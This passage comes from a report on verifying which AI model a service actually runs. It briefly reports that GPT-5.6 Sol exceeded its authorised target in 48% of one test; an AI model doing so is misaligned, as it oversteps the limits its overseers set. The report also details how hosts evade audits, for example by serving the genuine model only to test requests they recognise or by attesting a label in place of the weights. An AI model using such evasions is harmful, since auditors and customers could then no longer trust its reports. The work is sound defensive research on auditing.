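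The list defines in advance how much a host may change before it counts as serving a different model. B8 passes if the bank's list for loan-1 includes 8-bit versions, and otherwise it is a substitute. This works only if the list is drawn up honestly and is complete. A host could negotiate a list so broad that a customer would object to much of it, or be falsely accused over a harmless setting that nobody thought to include. CertClaim also assumes that an honest host keeps the same configuration throughout the test. A service that switches reasoning on and off for different requests would violate that assumption.

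| Method | What it measures | Honest changes it tolerates | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Wording of sampled answers | Very few | Misses small shares of substituted answers |
| KBF | Repeated answers about obscure facts | Many changes of prompt and temperature | False alarms when reasoning settings change |
| AgentProv | Choices between equivalent tools | Some changes of prompt | 20% false alarms even in default settings, in Lu and colleagues' reimplementation |
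| *Forty Questions* | One-word answers | Short system prompts, with some loss of accuracy | Can't recognise a model outside its panel |
| CertClaim | Behaviour on coding tasks, plus other probes | Any configuration on the agreed list | Misses some merged models |

KBF's tolerance is also a weakness, because fine-tuning may leave a model's half-known facts unchanged. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, KBF did no better than chance at distinguishing further-trained models from the original. It would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the bank was running B or its parent, A.

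### Resellers that advertise well-known models

Customers have particular reason to test resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to closed models without documenting where their own access comes from. Some sell it in countries where the developer doesn't. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

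They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers with LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its replies to a few specially written questions. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised.

Some of these mismatches are more worrying than others. Four endpoints matched small open-weight models from other developers. Two advertised as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, one advertised as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, and one advertised as DeepSeek-Chat resembled Gemma 2 9B. Another four matched a larger or newer model than the customer had paid for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, so cost-cutting is an unlikely explanation for those.

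The last three cases involved DeepSeek's aliases. Two endpoints were advertised as DeepSeek-Reasoner but matched DeepSeek-Chat. From August 2025, those names referred to two modes of one model, so if the tests took place after that, the endpoints may have served the right weights in the wrong reasoning mode. The third endpoint was advertised as DeepSeek-Chat but matched V3-0324, the model that DeepSeek's alias had pointed to until that August.

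The figure also depends on how reliable LLMmap is. In a check with six endpoints whose models Zhang and colleagues knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. But Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged five of 16 honest endpoints, and at that rate a tester would expect seven or eight flags from 24 honest ones. The four matches with small open-weight models have some independent support, because Model Equality Testing rejected all four endpoints on both the science and mathematics benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the model but does not prove it, and that a mismatch does not establish intent. A reseller might have bought access from someone who misdescribed the model.

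An identity match did not guarantee that the service worked properly. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Benchmark scores can also be misleading, because different models can have similar scores. Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a set of advanced science questions, close to the official GPT-4o mini's 44.6%.

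Under one jailbreak technique, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A safety paper that used a reseller could therefore have reported the model as safer than it was.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

A host can also send most requests to the advertised model and a few to a cheaper one. Suppose it diverts 5% of requests at random, and a customer sends 50 independent test requests, or probes. Suppose also that the customer could recognise every substituted answer. The chance that none of the 50 goes to the cheaper model is

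$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8%. In general, if a share π of requests goes elsewhere, *n* probes all miss it with probability $(1-\pi)^n$. The customer would need 59 probes to have a 95% chance of catching a 5% diversion, and 299 to catch one of 1%.

Real tests do worse because they can't recognise every substituted answer. If 5% of requests are diverted and only one in five substituted answers is recognisable, 50 probes miss the diversion about 61% of the time. A single odd answer doesn't prove substitution, because the genuine model sometimes gives odd answers too. Suppose the genuine model's answers differ from the reference answers on 2% of probes and the cheaper model's differ on 40%. Diverting 5% of requests to the cheaper model raises the overall rate from 2% to 3.9%. The customer would need more than 800 probes for a 95% chance of detecting this with a 5% false-alarm rate.

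The probes may not be independent. In Fang and colleagues' experiments on partial substitution, each request carried up to ten questions, and the host routed the whole request to one model. Fifty questions could therefore fit in only five requests. If the host diverted 5% of requests, there would be a 77% chance that none of those five was diverted. A host might also route by customer, region or time of day, so an auditor with one account could send thousands of probes without reaching the cheaper model. Routing can also depend on content. For example, fifty questions about dessert would never have triggered Claude Fable 5's switch to Opus 4.8.

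Published methods can't yet reliably detect a 5% diversion. With two rounds of questions, KBF reached a 95% detection rate only once 15–55% of requests were substituted, depending on the two models. With one batch of coding tasks, CertClaim detected 71–100% of services that diverted about a quarter of their traffic. Even confirming a diversion wouldn't show which model had answered a particular request. If the bank learned that loan-1 had sent 5% of Friday's applications to another model, the applicant still couldn't tell whether theirs was among them.

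### Watching for changes over time

A customer who can't obtain a trusted reference can compare an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues note that their test works the same way if the first sample comes from the same API at an earlier date, so it can also monitor a closed model. Stability Monitor, another 2026 method, also tracks endpoints over time. According to *Forty Questions*, it detects changes in a model's version, serving software and quantization from the distribution of the model's outputs, and it has found that some hosts of a model are more stable than others.

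If the auditor had saved enough of Monday's answers from loan-1, a monitor might have shown on Friday that something had changed, even with no notice from the bank. But the auditor couldn't have told from the alarm whether the engineer had replaced the weights or edited the system prompt. An unchanged result shows only that the service's answers resemble its earlier ones. If a host substituted a cheaper model before the customer collected the first sample, that model's answers would become the monitor's baseline.

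The monitor also has to allow for ordinary variation. *Forty Questions* cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions to 1,000 requests with randomness turned off, because the server's workload affected the calculations. A monitor that reacted to any change in wording would constantly raise false alarms. Even a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% has about a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a month if a customer runs it daily on an unchanged service. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes small silent updates harder to detect.

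### When the operator recognises the test

A host that recognises a test request can answer it with the genuine model and answer all other requests with a cheaper one. It can easily recognise public benchmarks and fixed questions about identity by comparing each request with a stored list. If it recognises every test request, the tester gets the same answers an honest host would have given, so analysing them cannot reveal the substitution. Passing a test is therefore good evidence against accidental or careless substitution, but much weaker evidence against deliberate substitution by a host that expects to be tested.

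Lu and colleagues tested their detection method against a host that recognises some of the probes. The method normally detected the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B every time, but the rate fell to 15% when the host used the genuine model to answer half of the single-question probes. The method still detected more obvious substitutes by their behaviour on the coding tasks.

Testers can make their probes harder to spot. KBF generates new questions for each model and can reword them. *Forty Questions* worked about equally well with most random sets of 40 from its list, though the paper didn't test it against a host that was trying to cheat. Probes that resemble ordinary work may be the hardest to spot. Given ten leaked tests, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of CertClaim's artificial coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of the tests that Lu and colleagues built from real software issues,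 which came from the same projects as other users' requests. The bank could likewise draw its probes from past loan applications, with the personal details changed, so that a host would struggle to tell them from the bank's ordinary requests.

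## Can an operator prove which model is answering?

An operator has the weights, machines and logs, so it can offer much better evidence than a customer could get by sampling answers. How convincing that evidence is depends on who is judging it. A check that satisfies the bank's own engineers may do little to convince an applicant who suspects the bank of lying.

### Checking the weights as they load

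The simplest check is to hash the weights before the server loads them and compare the result with the hash of the approved checkpoint. Kliukovkin shows that it is easy to put the check in the wrong place. Many companies run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Before Kubernetes starts a job, it can run an admission check, which might refuse any software package without an approved signature. But the weights are usually not in that package. On KServe, a model-serving platform for Kubernetes, a helper program normally downloads them from a storage address after the admission check.

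The admission check can therefore examine the address but not the file. If someone replaces the file before the download, the server starts with unapproved weights and the admission record still shows no problem. To prevent this, the check has to cover the bytes that reach the server. Two of KServe's four delivery routes package the model in a form that an admission check can tie to a particular hash. In the other two, only the helper program handles the bytes, so Kliukovkin has proposed checking them there. Under the proposal, which the KServe community was still reviewing, the server would refuse to start if the signature was missing as well as if it was invalid, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete the signature.

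The check can add almost no time to a download, so time is not a good reason to skip it. For a 140-gigabyte model that took 37 minutes to download, hashing the file during the download added less than 0.1% to that time. Reading the file again afterwards to hash it added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

However, the check runs only once. Someone with access to the running job could change the file afterwards, and if only the server program restarts, it reads the file again without a new check. For example, an engineer could overwrite B with B8 after the bank has verified B.

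This kind of check shows the bank that the approved file arrived, and it relies on the bank's own machines and staff. It protects an honest operator against a compromised storage service. Kliukovkin's design assumes that the people running the cluster are trustworthy, which an outside customer may have no reason to assume.

### What a published hash proves

If the bank returned the hash of B with every answer from loan-1, this would prove nothing about the process that produced the answer. The bank's software could copy the hash from a settings file, just as it copies the model's name. For an open-weight model, anyone can download the file and compute the correct hash without serving the model.

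A signature would prove only that the bank made the claim. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that every field in such a record comes from the software whose integrity is in question. Sokolov compares the record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. An investigator would also want the flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and the crew cannot edit.

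The published hash still has some value. It replaces a vague name with a precise claim, so the bank can't later say that "loan-1" meant something else. If an investigator obtained the bank's disks and found only B8 on them, that would be evidence against the bank's claim.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the closest thing to a flight recorder for computation. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. It can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what it is running. To attest an answer, the host and the customer would take these steps:

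1. As the environment starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads. This hash is the measurement, and any change to the software changes it.
2. The processor holds a signing key that the operator can't read. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the key, so outsiders can recognise its signatures.
3. The customer sends a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
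4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the challenge. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurement against the expected value.
5. To cover a particular answer, the software also puts a hash of the weights, the request and the answer into the report before the processor signs it.

A host could reuse an old report if there were no challenge, and it could show a genuine report from one machine while sending answers from another if the fifth step were skipped.

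The measurement at startup usually covers the operating system and the serving software. The weights are loaded later, so the processor doesn't measure them directly. It measures the software, which then hashes the weights. The customer therefore needs to know what that software does. If the bank wrote a secret serving program, a valid report would show that the program had run, but the program could put any hash the bank chose into the report. Cai and colleagues conclude that this kind of attestation needs open-source serving software and a reliable way to distribute the expected hashes. They also note that it moves the customer's trust from the host to the hardware manufacturer.

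### Attesting a label or measuring the weights

An attestation can be valid and still say nothing about the weights. Sokolov's experiment used a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose registers record what a machine has loaded. Software can add to a register but can't simply overwrite it. To record a new component with digest *d*, the TPM combines it with the register's old value and hashes the two together:

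$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d).$$

The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.

Sokolov assigned one register to the model and had the TPM sign reports covering the registers, a fresh challenge, and a hash of the outcome. The checking software accepted a fresh report with the expected register values. It flagged a report made after Sokolov changed the model's register, treated a replayed report as expired, and rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine report.

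The experiment showed that the steps fit together, but it didn't measure a model. Sokolov put a stand-in digest in the register instead of the hash of a weights file, and the "swapped model" was another stand-in digest. The TPM was emulated in software, so the experiment offers no hardware guarantee, as Sokolov acknowledges.

If the bank's start-up script worked the same way, it would record a digest of the words "loan model B". After the engineer copied B8 into place, the script would record the same digest, the registers would match, and the customer would receive a valid attestation for the wrong model. Sokolov notes that measuring the model file itself takes engineering work that not every deployment has done. Anyone relying on an attestation should find out exactly which bytes the software hashed.

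### Tying an answer to the weights

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a system that does hash the weights. KNOX lets regulators test AI agents before release without seeing the developer's weights. The agent's control software runs in a TEE on an Intel processor, and the model's calculations run on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, which has a TEE of its own. For each call to a model, KNOX signs a record of the form

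$$\text{Sign}\big(H(w, x, y),\ E_{\text{GPU}}\big),$$

where *w* is the weights, *x* the input, *y* the output and $E_{\text{GPU}}$ the graphics processor's own attestation. A regulator checks that the hash of the weights matches the claimed model. Several regulators can check the same record separately, without contacting the developer.

Hashing a large model for every answer would be slow, so KNOX hashes the model once per run and only the input and output for each answer. At start-up, it also creates a key inside the TEE and has the hardware certify that key. Signing a record with this key takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 5 milliseconds for a signature from the hardware. In tests with models of 8 billion to 14 billion weights, KNOX's checks and records added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the time added by the TEE itself.

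If loan-1 had run on such a system, Friday's applicant could have received a record containing the hash of B8. The bank couldn't create that evidence after a complaint. It could run the application through B8 again and attest the new answer, but this wouldn't prove what happened on Friday.

Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine. This is a serious gap when the customer doubts the host, because the host often owns the machine or can get into the building. Researchers have recently extracted secrets from TEEs by inserting a device between the processor and its memory. An operator who obtained the signing key this way could sign false reports that would pass every check. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX's guarantees would hold against these attacks only once manufacturers have built defences.

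### Repeating the calculation

Someone who has the weights can check an answer without special hardware by running the model again. But comparing the two texts is a poor test, because reruns of the same model often differ, even with the randomness turned off. Sokolov points out that an exact repeat would require a record of the settings and the random number generator's state, as well as software and hardware that do the arithmetic identically.

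Activation commitments let a verifier check which model produced an answer without generating the answer again. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it processes each token. The host sends a compact summary of them with its answer. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the weights and compares the resulting activations with the summary. It can process the whole answer in one pass, which takes less computing time than generating it token by token.

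*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of research on the security of hosted models, describes TOPLOC as a method of this type. TOPLOC uses locality-sensitive hashes, which, unlike cryptographic ones, stay similar when the inputs are similar. According to the survey, it can detect a change of model, prompt or numerical precision while tolerating the small differences caused by ordinary hardware variation.

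The verifier has to decide how much difference to accept. Zhou and colleagues include such an allowance in their definition of an honest service, part of which is

$$D\big(S(x), M^*(x)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

Here *S(x)* is the distribution of the service's answers to *x*, *M\*(x)* is the distribution of answers from the model the customer paid for, *D* is an agreed measure of distance, and ε is the tolerance.

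Choosing a tolerance for activations involves the same trade-off as in proof-of-learning. Suppose honest reruns of B differ by up to 2 units, while B8 usually differs from B by 5 to 9. A tolerance of 3 would separate them well. But if B8 differed by only 1.5 on simple applications, those answers would pass, and lowering the tolerance to 1 would reject some honest reruns.

A host could also pass by writing an answer with a cheaper model, running the finished text through B once, and sending a correct summary of B's activations. This works because activations depend on the weights and the text, not on how the text was written. To catch it, the verifier would also have to check whether B was likely to have chosen those words.

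This method requires trusting whoever repeats the calculation. Customers can repeat it themselves if the model is open-weight and they have the hardware. For a closed model, they need an auditor to whom the developer has given the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover a single answer as well as a training run, and the customer would not have to trust a hardware manufacturer. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the host produces a proof that running the committed weights on the stated input gives the stated output. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

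The difficulty is the time it takes to create the proof. Zhou and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, can create a proof for a model with up to 13 billion weights in less than 15 minutes. If the bank received 1,000 applications a day and each needed a 15-minute proof, the proofs would take 250 hours of computing time a day. The bank might reasonably create proofs only for a random sample or for disputed decisions, provided it had saved the exact inputs and outputs.

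The customer also needs evidence that the committed weights are those of a tested model, because even a perfect proof could link an answer to a commitment that no auditor had connected with one.

### What each method costs

| Method | What it can prove | Whose word it relies on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check at loading | The approved file reached the server | The operator's | Under 0.1% of download time if done during the download (Kliukovkin) |
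| TEE with a record for each answer | Known software ran these weights and gave this answer | The hardware manufacturer's | About 3–15% of throughput (Cai and colleagues), plus under 1% for the records (Duddu and colleagues) |
| Activation commitment | The activations fit these weights, within a tolerance | Whoever repeats the calculation | Roughly one more pass through the model for each answer checked |
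| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights give this answer | Nobody's, if the mathematics and software are sound | Up to 15 minutes per proof (Zhou and colleagues) |

The range for TEEs comes from a 2025 test of one model with 8 billion weights on a single H100. The TEE cut throughput by 15.4% with one request at a time and by 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy host works. With 64 requests, however, customers waited 16% longer for the first token. Zhou and colleagues put the overhead below 7% for most requests and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. They attribute most of the remaining overhead to encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics processor.

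Among the methods that could convince a distrustful customer which model produced a particular answer, only TEEs look affordable for every request to a large service. Activation commitments seem better suited to spot checks.

### Proving the served system

Even if all four methods succeed, the customer can still have a false impression of the service. For example, if a manager added a line to the system prompt telling the model to treat applicants under 25 as high risk, the hash of B would stay the same.

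KNOX's record includes a hash of the full input, so a changed prompt would change the record. But an applicant who knew only their own part of the input couldn't recompute that hash or see what the bank had added. If a filter outside the TEE replaced the answer afterwards, the applicant could notice, because the text they received wouldn't match the attested output. If a filter blocked the request before it reached the model, there might be no record.

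The software that chooses words from the model's probabilities can also change the result. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, gives a short proof that adjusting those probabilities can make one model behave exactly like another, provided the first model gives at least some probability to every word the second might choose. If *P(w)* is the probability that the model gives to word *w* and *Q(w)* is the one the operator wants, the software adds

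$$\log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

to the model's score for that word. Suppose B gives "approve" a probability of 0.62 and "decline" 0.38. Subtracting about 0.22 from the first score and adding about 0.27 to the second makes the two equally likely. An attestation of B's weights would still be correct, and the applicant couldn't tell from the answers whether the bank had changed the model or the software around it.

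Camargo therefore proposes a composite commitment, in which the operator signs the hashes of several components together:

$$R = \text{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta), H(\mathcal{I}), H(\mathcal{S}), H(C), t\big).$$

The components are the weights θ, the policy $\mathcal{I}$ that alters or filters the model's output, the settings $\mathcal{S}$ for choosing words, and the serving code *C*, and *t* is the time. Camargo also describes a deployment manifest that adds hashes of the system prompt, the document retrieval setup, and any changes to the model's activations, but omits the serving code and the time. A bank that wanted to cover all of loan-1 would have to combine the two lists.

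It would also have to add routing, which is on neither list. If loan-1 sends some applications to B and others to B8, each server could hold a valid attestation. A record for every answer would show which weights had handled an application, but not why the application was routed to them. The customer would also have to insist on a record for every answer, because otherwise the host could attest some answers and send the rest through an unmeasured server.

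Even KNOX doesn't measure everything directly. It creates new limits for each task on what an agent may do on the computer, and the measurement made at launch can't include them because they don't exist yet. Duddu and colleagues say that the hardware's report alone can't verify that the software installed these limits, and they suggest adding them to the measured registers later.

A composite commitment lets the bank keep its prompt secret and still show an auditor whether it has changed. But even correcting a spelling mistake would change the hash, so a person would still have to judge whether each change mattered. Camargo adds that attestation can show that a declared policy ran, but not that the policy was fair or legal. Camargo does not report building or testing the proposed system.

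### What is in use

Parts of this technology are already on the market. Red Hat ships a tool that checks model signatures before a server starts, according to Kliukovkin, and NVIDIA sells graphics processors with a TEE. Zhou and colleagues cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a production service with hardware attestation. Apple also publishes the software images, so outsiders can compare the attestations with them. Attesting a machine's software proves less than signing each answer together with a hash of the weights, which no production system does, according to Sharif's draft. KNOX is still a prototype, but Duddu and colleagues say it would also work for ordinary chatbots, using records of each session like those in PAL\*M, an earlier attestation framework.

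Zhou and colleagues' survey lists no evaluation of zkLLM, TOPLOC or NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode on a production service. The survey covers published studies, so it could have missed unpublished commercial use. It found ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms for protecting customers against a provider, all of which require the provider's cooperation. None of the standards and laws it compared, including the EU's AI Act, requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed a request.

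## When does an evaluation or audit apply to the deployed system?

Customers who can't verify which model handled a request often rely on a developer's published safety results or an auditor's certificate. For those results to apply, the tested system must have had the reported property, and customers must now be reaching that system or one similar enough for the results to carry over. Ristea and Mavroudis treat these as two separate assertions.

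Evidence of lineage alone supports neither assertion. Even with a complete development record for B, someone still has to run B to find out whether its recommendation changes when only the applicant's name changes. The record also cannot show that B assessed Friday's applicants.

People often treat a model's evaluation results as if they also applied to models derived from it. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that this is routine with quantized models. Developers evaluate the full-precision version and apply the results to the compressed one, and few recheck them. Knowing that B8 is a quantized copy of B can help an auditor decide which tests to repeat, but it doesn't replace those tests.

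### Tracing an API response to a safety evaluation

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken link that outsiders can check between the model in a published evaluation and the system that answers customers. They scored nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, and seven hosts on four more. The questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and safety evaluations.

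One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, using a scoring guide fixed beforehand. A co-author then checked whether each cited passage justified its score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores, but didn't score the providers again, so it is unknown how often two raters would have disagreed. Where every developer scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

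| What an outsider could find | Developers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| API names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can fix on | 5 |
| Terms of service that leave outside benchmarking unrestricted | 3 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind each alias | 2 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, partially |
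| A way to match an API response to its evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 |

The developers test their models, and six of the nine also publish safety comparisons between successive versions. But outsiders lack a way to connect these results to the service they use.

Anthropic came closest to satisfying the criterion. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and its API offers fixed identifiers. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so they don't all describe the released model. For this reason, Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic the point but called the criterion only partially satisfied.

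The score of zero for matching responses to evaluations depends on a strict standard. In the main text, Abraham and Bucknall require a public way to verify that the served weights, system prompt and classifiers are the same ones used in the evaluation. Since no production system signs each answer with a hash of its weights, a zero was almost inevitable. The scoring notes require only that an outsider can link a response to an evaluation using public information. By that looser standard, Anthropic's documents for Opus 4.7 might have earned some credit.

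A developer's total score is a poor guide to whether its evaluations apply to its service. OpenAI had the most points, 23 out of 37, but scored zero on naming the tested snapshot, matching responses to evaluations and tying its content policy to a version.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for variants called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't link the variants to dated snapshots, so an auditor can't tell whether the scores apply to that snapshot. OpenAI could state the link in one sentence, but the auditor would still have only OpenAI's word that requests for the snapshot reach the tested weights, prompt and classifiers. The auditor also can't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied during the tests, since those policies cover the whole service.

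The auditor might try to repeat the tests, but OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems. Abraham and Bucknall count six developers whose terms could discourage outside testing. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five developers have broader clauses about competing products, which may or may not cover an independent safety audit, depending on how they are interpreted. In July 2025, Anthropic used such a clause to end OpenAI's access to Claude, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of the concerns.

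Practices at two hosts show that better records are feasible. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to disclose the numerical precision of each model it serves. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator could use this hash to verify later that the served files are identical, but the evaluator would still have to trust Replicate to report the hash honestly.

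Different hosts may also keep different versions of a service running under the same model name. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. An auditor who measures a model's refusal rate on Azure may therefore overestimate its rate on OpenAI's API.

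*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports a separate audit that is easy to confuse with the scorecard. This audit checked the documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) for a versioned record of the tested model, an identifier for the served version, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows an earlier claim. No provider met the full chain-of-custody criterion. The two audits agree, which is reassuring, but both relied on what large providers had published, so they are not independent samples of the industry.

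The workshop paper also reports four small experiments on live services. In three of them, behaviour varied: between endpoints for DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated tests. The fourth covered answers that steer a user towards something safer without refusing outright, which a count of refusals would miss. The paper can't attribute the variations to particular causes, because no public information links those services to a specific tested model.

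### How much can the configuration change a result?

The gap in documentation matters more because systems with the same name can perform differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found this with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI tested the model on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI received later, succeeded in six of ten.

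With only ten attempts per checkpoint, chance alone could explain the difference between three and six successes (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.37). But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from a much stronger April version, which Anthropic released to its Project Glasswing partners. It is unclear whether these are the two checkpoints that AISI tested. Still, anyone who applied the earlier checkpoint's three-out-of-ten result to every system named Mythos Preview would probably have underestimated a later one.

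The results also depend on how much computation the tester allows. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who used more tokens might do better with the same checkpoint.

The software around a model can matter more than the checkpoint. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles, and a harness is the program that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

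The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort. With both at maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, which is the better comparison for judging the harness. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

ARC Prize doesn't treat either score as wrong. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Comparisons can mislead when the harness isn't named. Astra's 99.9% circulated widely beside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had published this comparison without a caveat. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3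 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score had tripled in July when the company turned on the same two features. A business that builds Astra into its own software may use only one of these features, or neither, and then has no good reason to expect 99.9%.

Sometimes the tested model isn't the released one. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Meta attributed the rating to "an experimental chat version". LMArena later said that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025).

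The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick had ranked second on LMArena. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The drop exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. But a developer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have downloaded a different model from the one with that rank.

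*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the launch. It also points out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one on a company's public API. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Private testing inflates scores even if the company releases the winning variant. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a random error of about 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, because it belongs to the variant with the luckiest error.

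### From a pre-release audit to the launch

In a pre-release audit, a developer lets an auditor test a model before the public can use it. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the audit certificate is meant to apply to the public service, so the auditor and the users need to know whether that service is the system the auditor tested. The developer may have trained the model further, rewritten the system prompt or adjusted the filters between the audit and the launch.

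To show that the audit still applies, the developer would need a record of the tested configuration, including hashes of the weights, prompts and filters, along with the settings and software versions. The auditor should receive that record when the tests begin, so that the developer can't write it afterwards to match the release. At launch, the developer would produce the same kind of record for the production service and explain any differences. If the auditor doesn't trust the developer's own account of production, the second record needs hardware attestation. The auditor could also send the public service some of the questions from the audit, which should catch an accidental mix-up.

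Some findings are more likely than others to hold when the tested system differs from the deployed one. Developers often test for dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, to see what the weights can do. If a model can't complete a cyberattack in those tests, adding a filter is unlikely to make it more capable. Anthropic's practice of reporting the highest figure from several snapshots similarly gives a cautious upper estimate. That estimate is too low if a later checkpoint is stronger than those tested, as seems to have happened with Mythos Preview. A refusal rate, however, depends directly on the prompt and filters, so the auditor has to measure it with the ones that customers will encounter.

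Published results don't always make clear which configuration was tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a new test, compared with 0% for Astra. The sentence leaves open whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If so, the comparison suggests a better-behaved model, but otherwise the safeguards may explain part of the improvement.

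### Which changes should reopen an evaluation?

Once a service is running, someone must decide which updates need new tests. Rules on AI often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them in terms of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
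| Drift | A large enough change in the pattern of answers to many fixed prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a set period |

The bank's new system prompt on Tuesday would set off the component trigger, even if no test detected any effect. The switch from B to B8 is harder to classify because Abraham and Bucknall count quantization as a change to the model, not to the deployment around it, and their list of components doesn't mention weights. As the proposal stands, the bank might not have to disclose the switch unless it crossed one of the other two thresholds. Adding the weights to the list would close that gap with little extra effort.

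The capability and drift triggers also require testing after every update, because nobody can know whether an update has crossed a threshold without measuring it. The component trigger needs only an accurate log of changes, but outsiders usually can't see those changes and must rely on the provider to report them.

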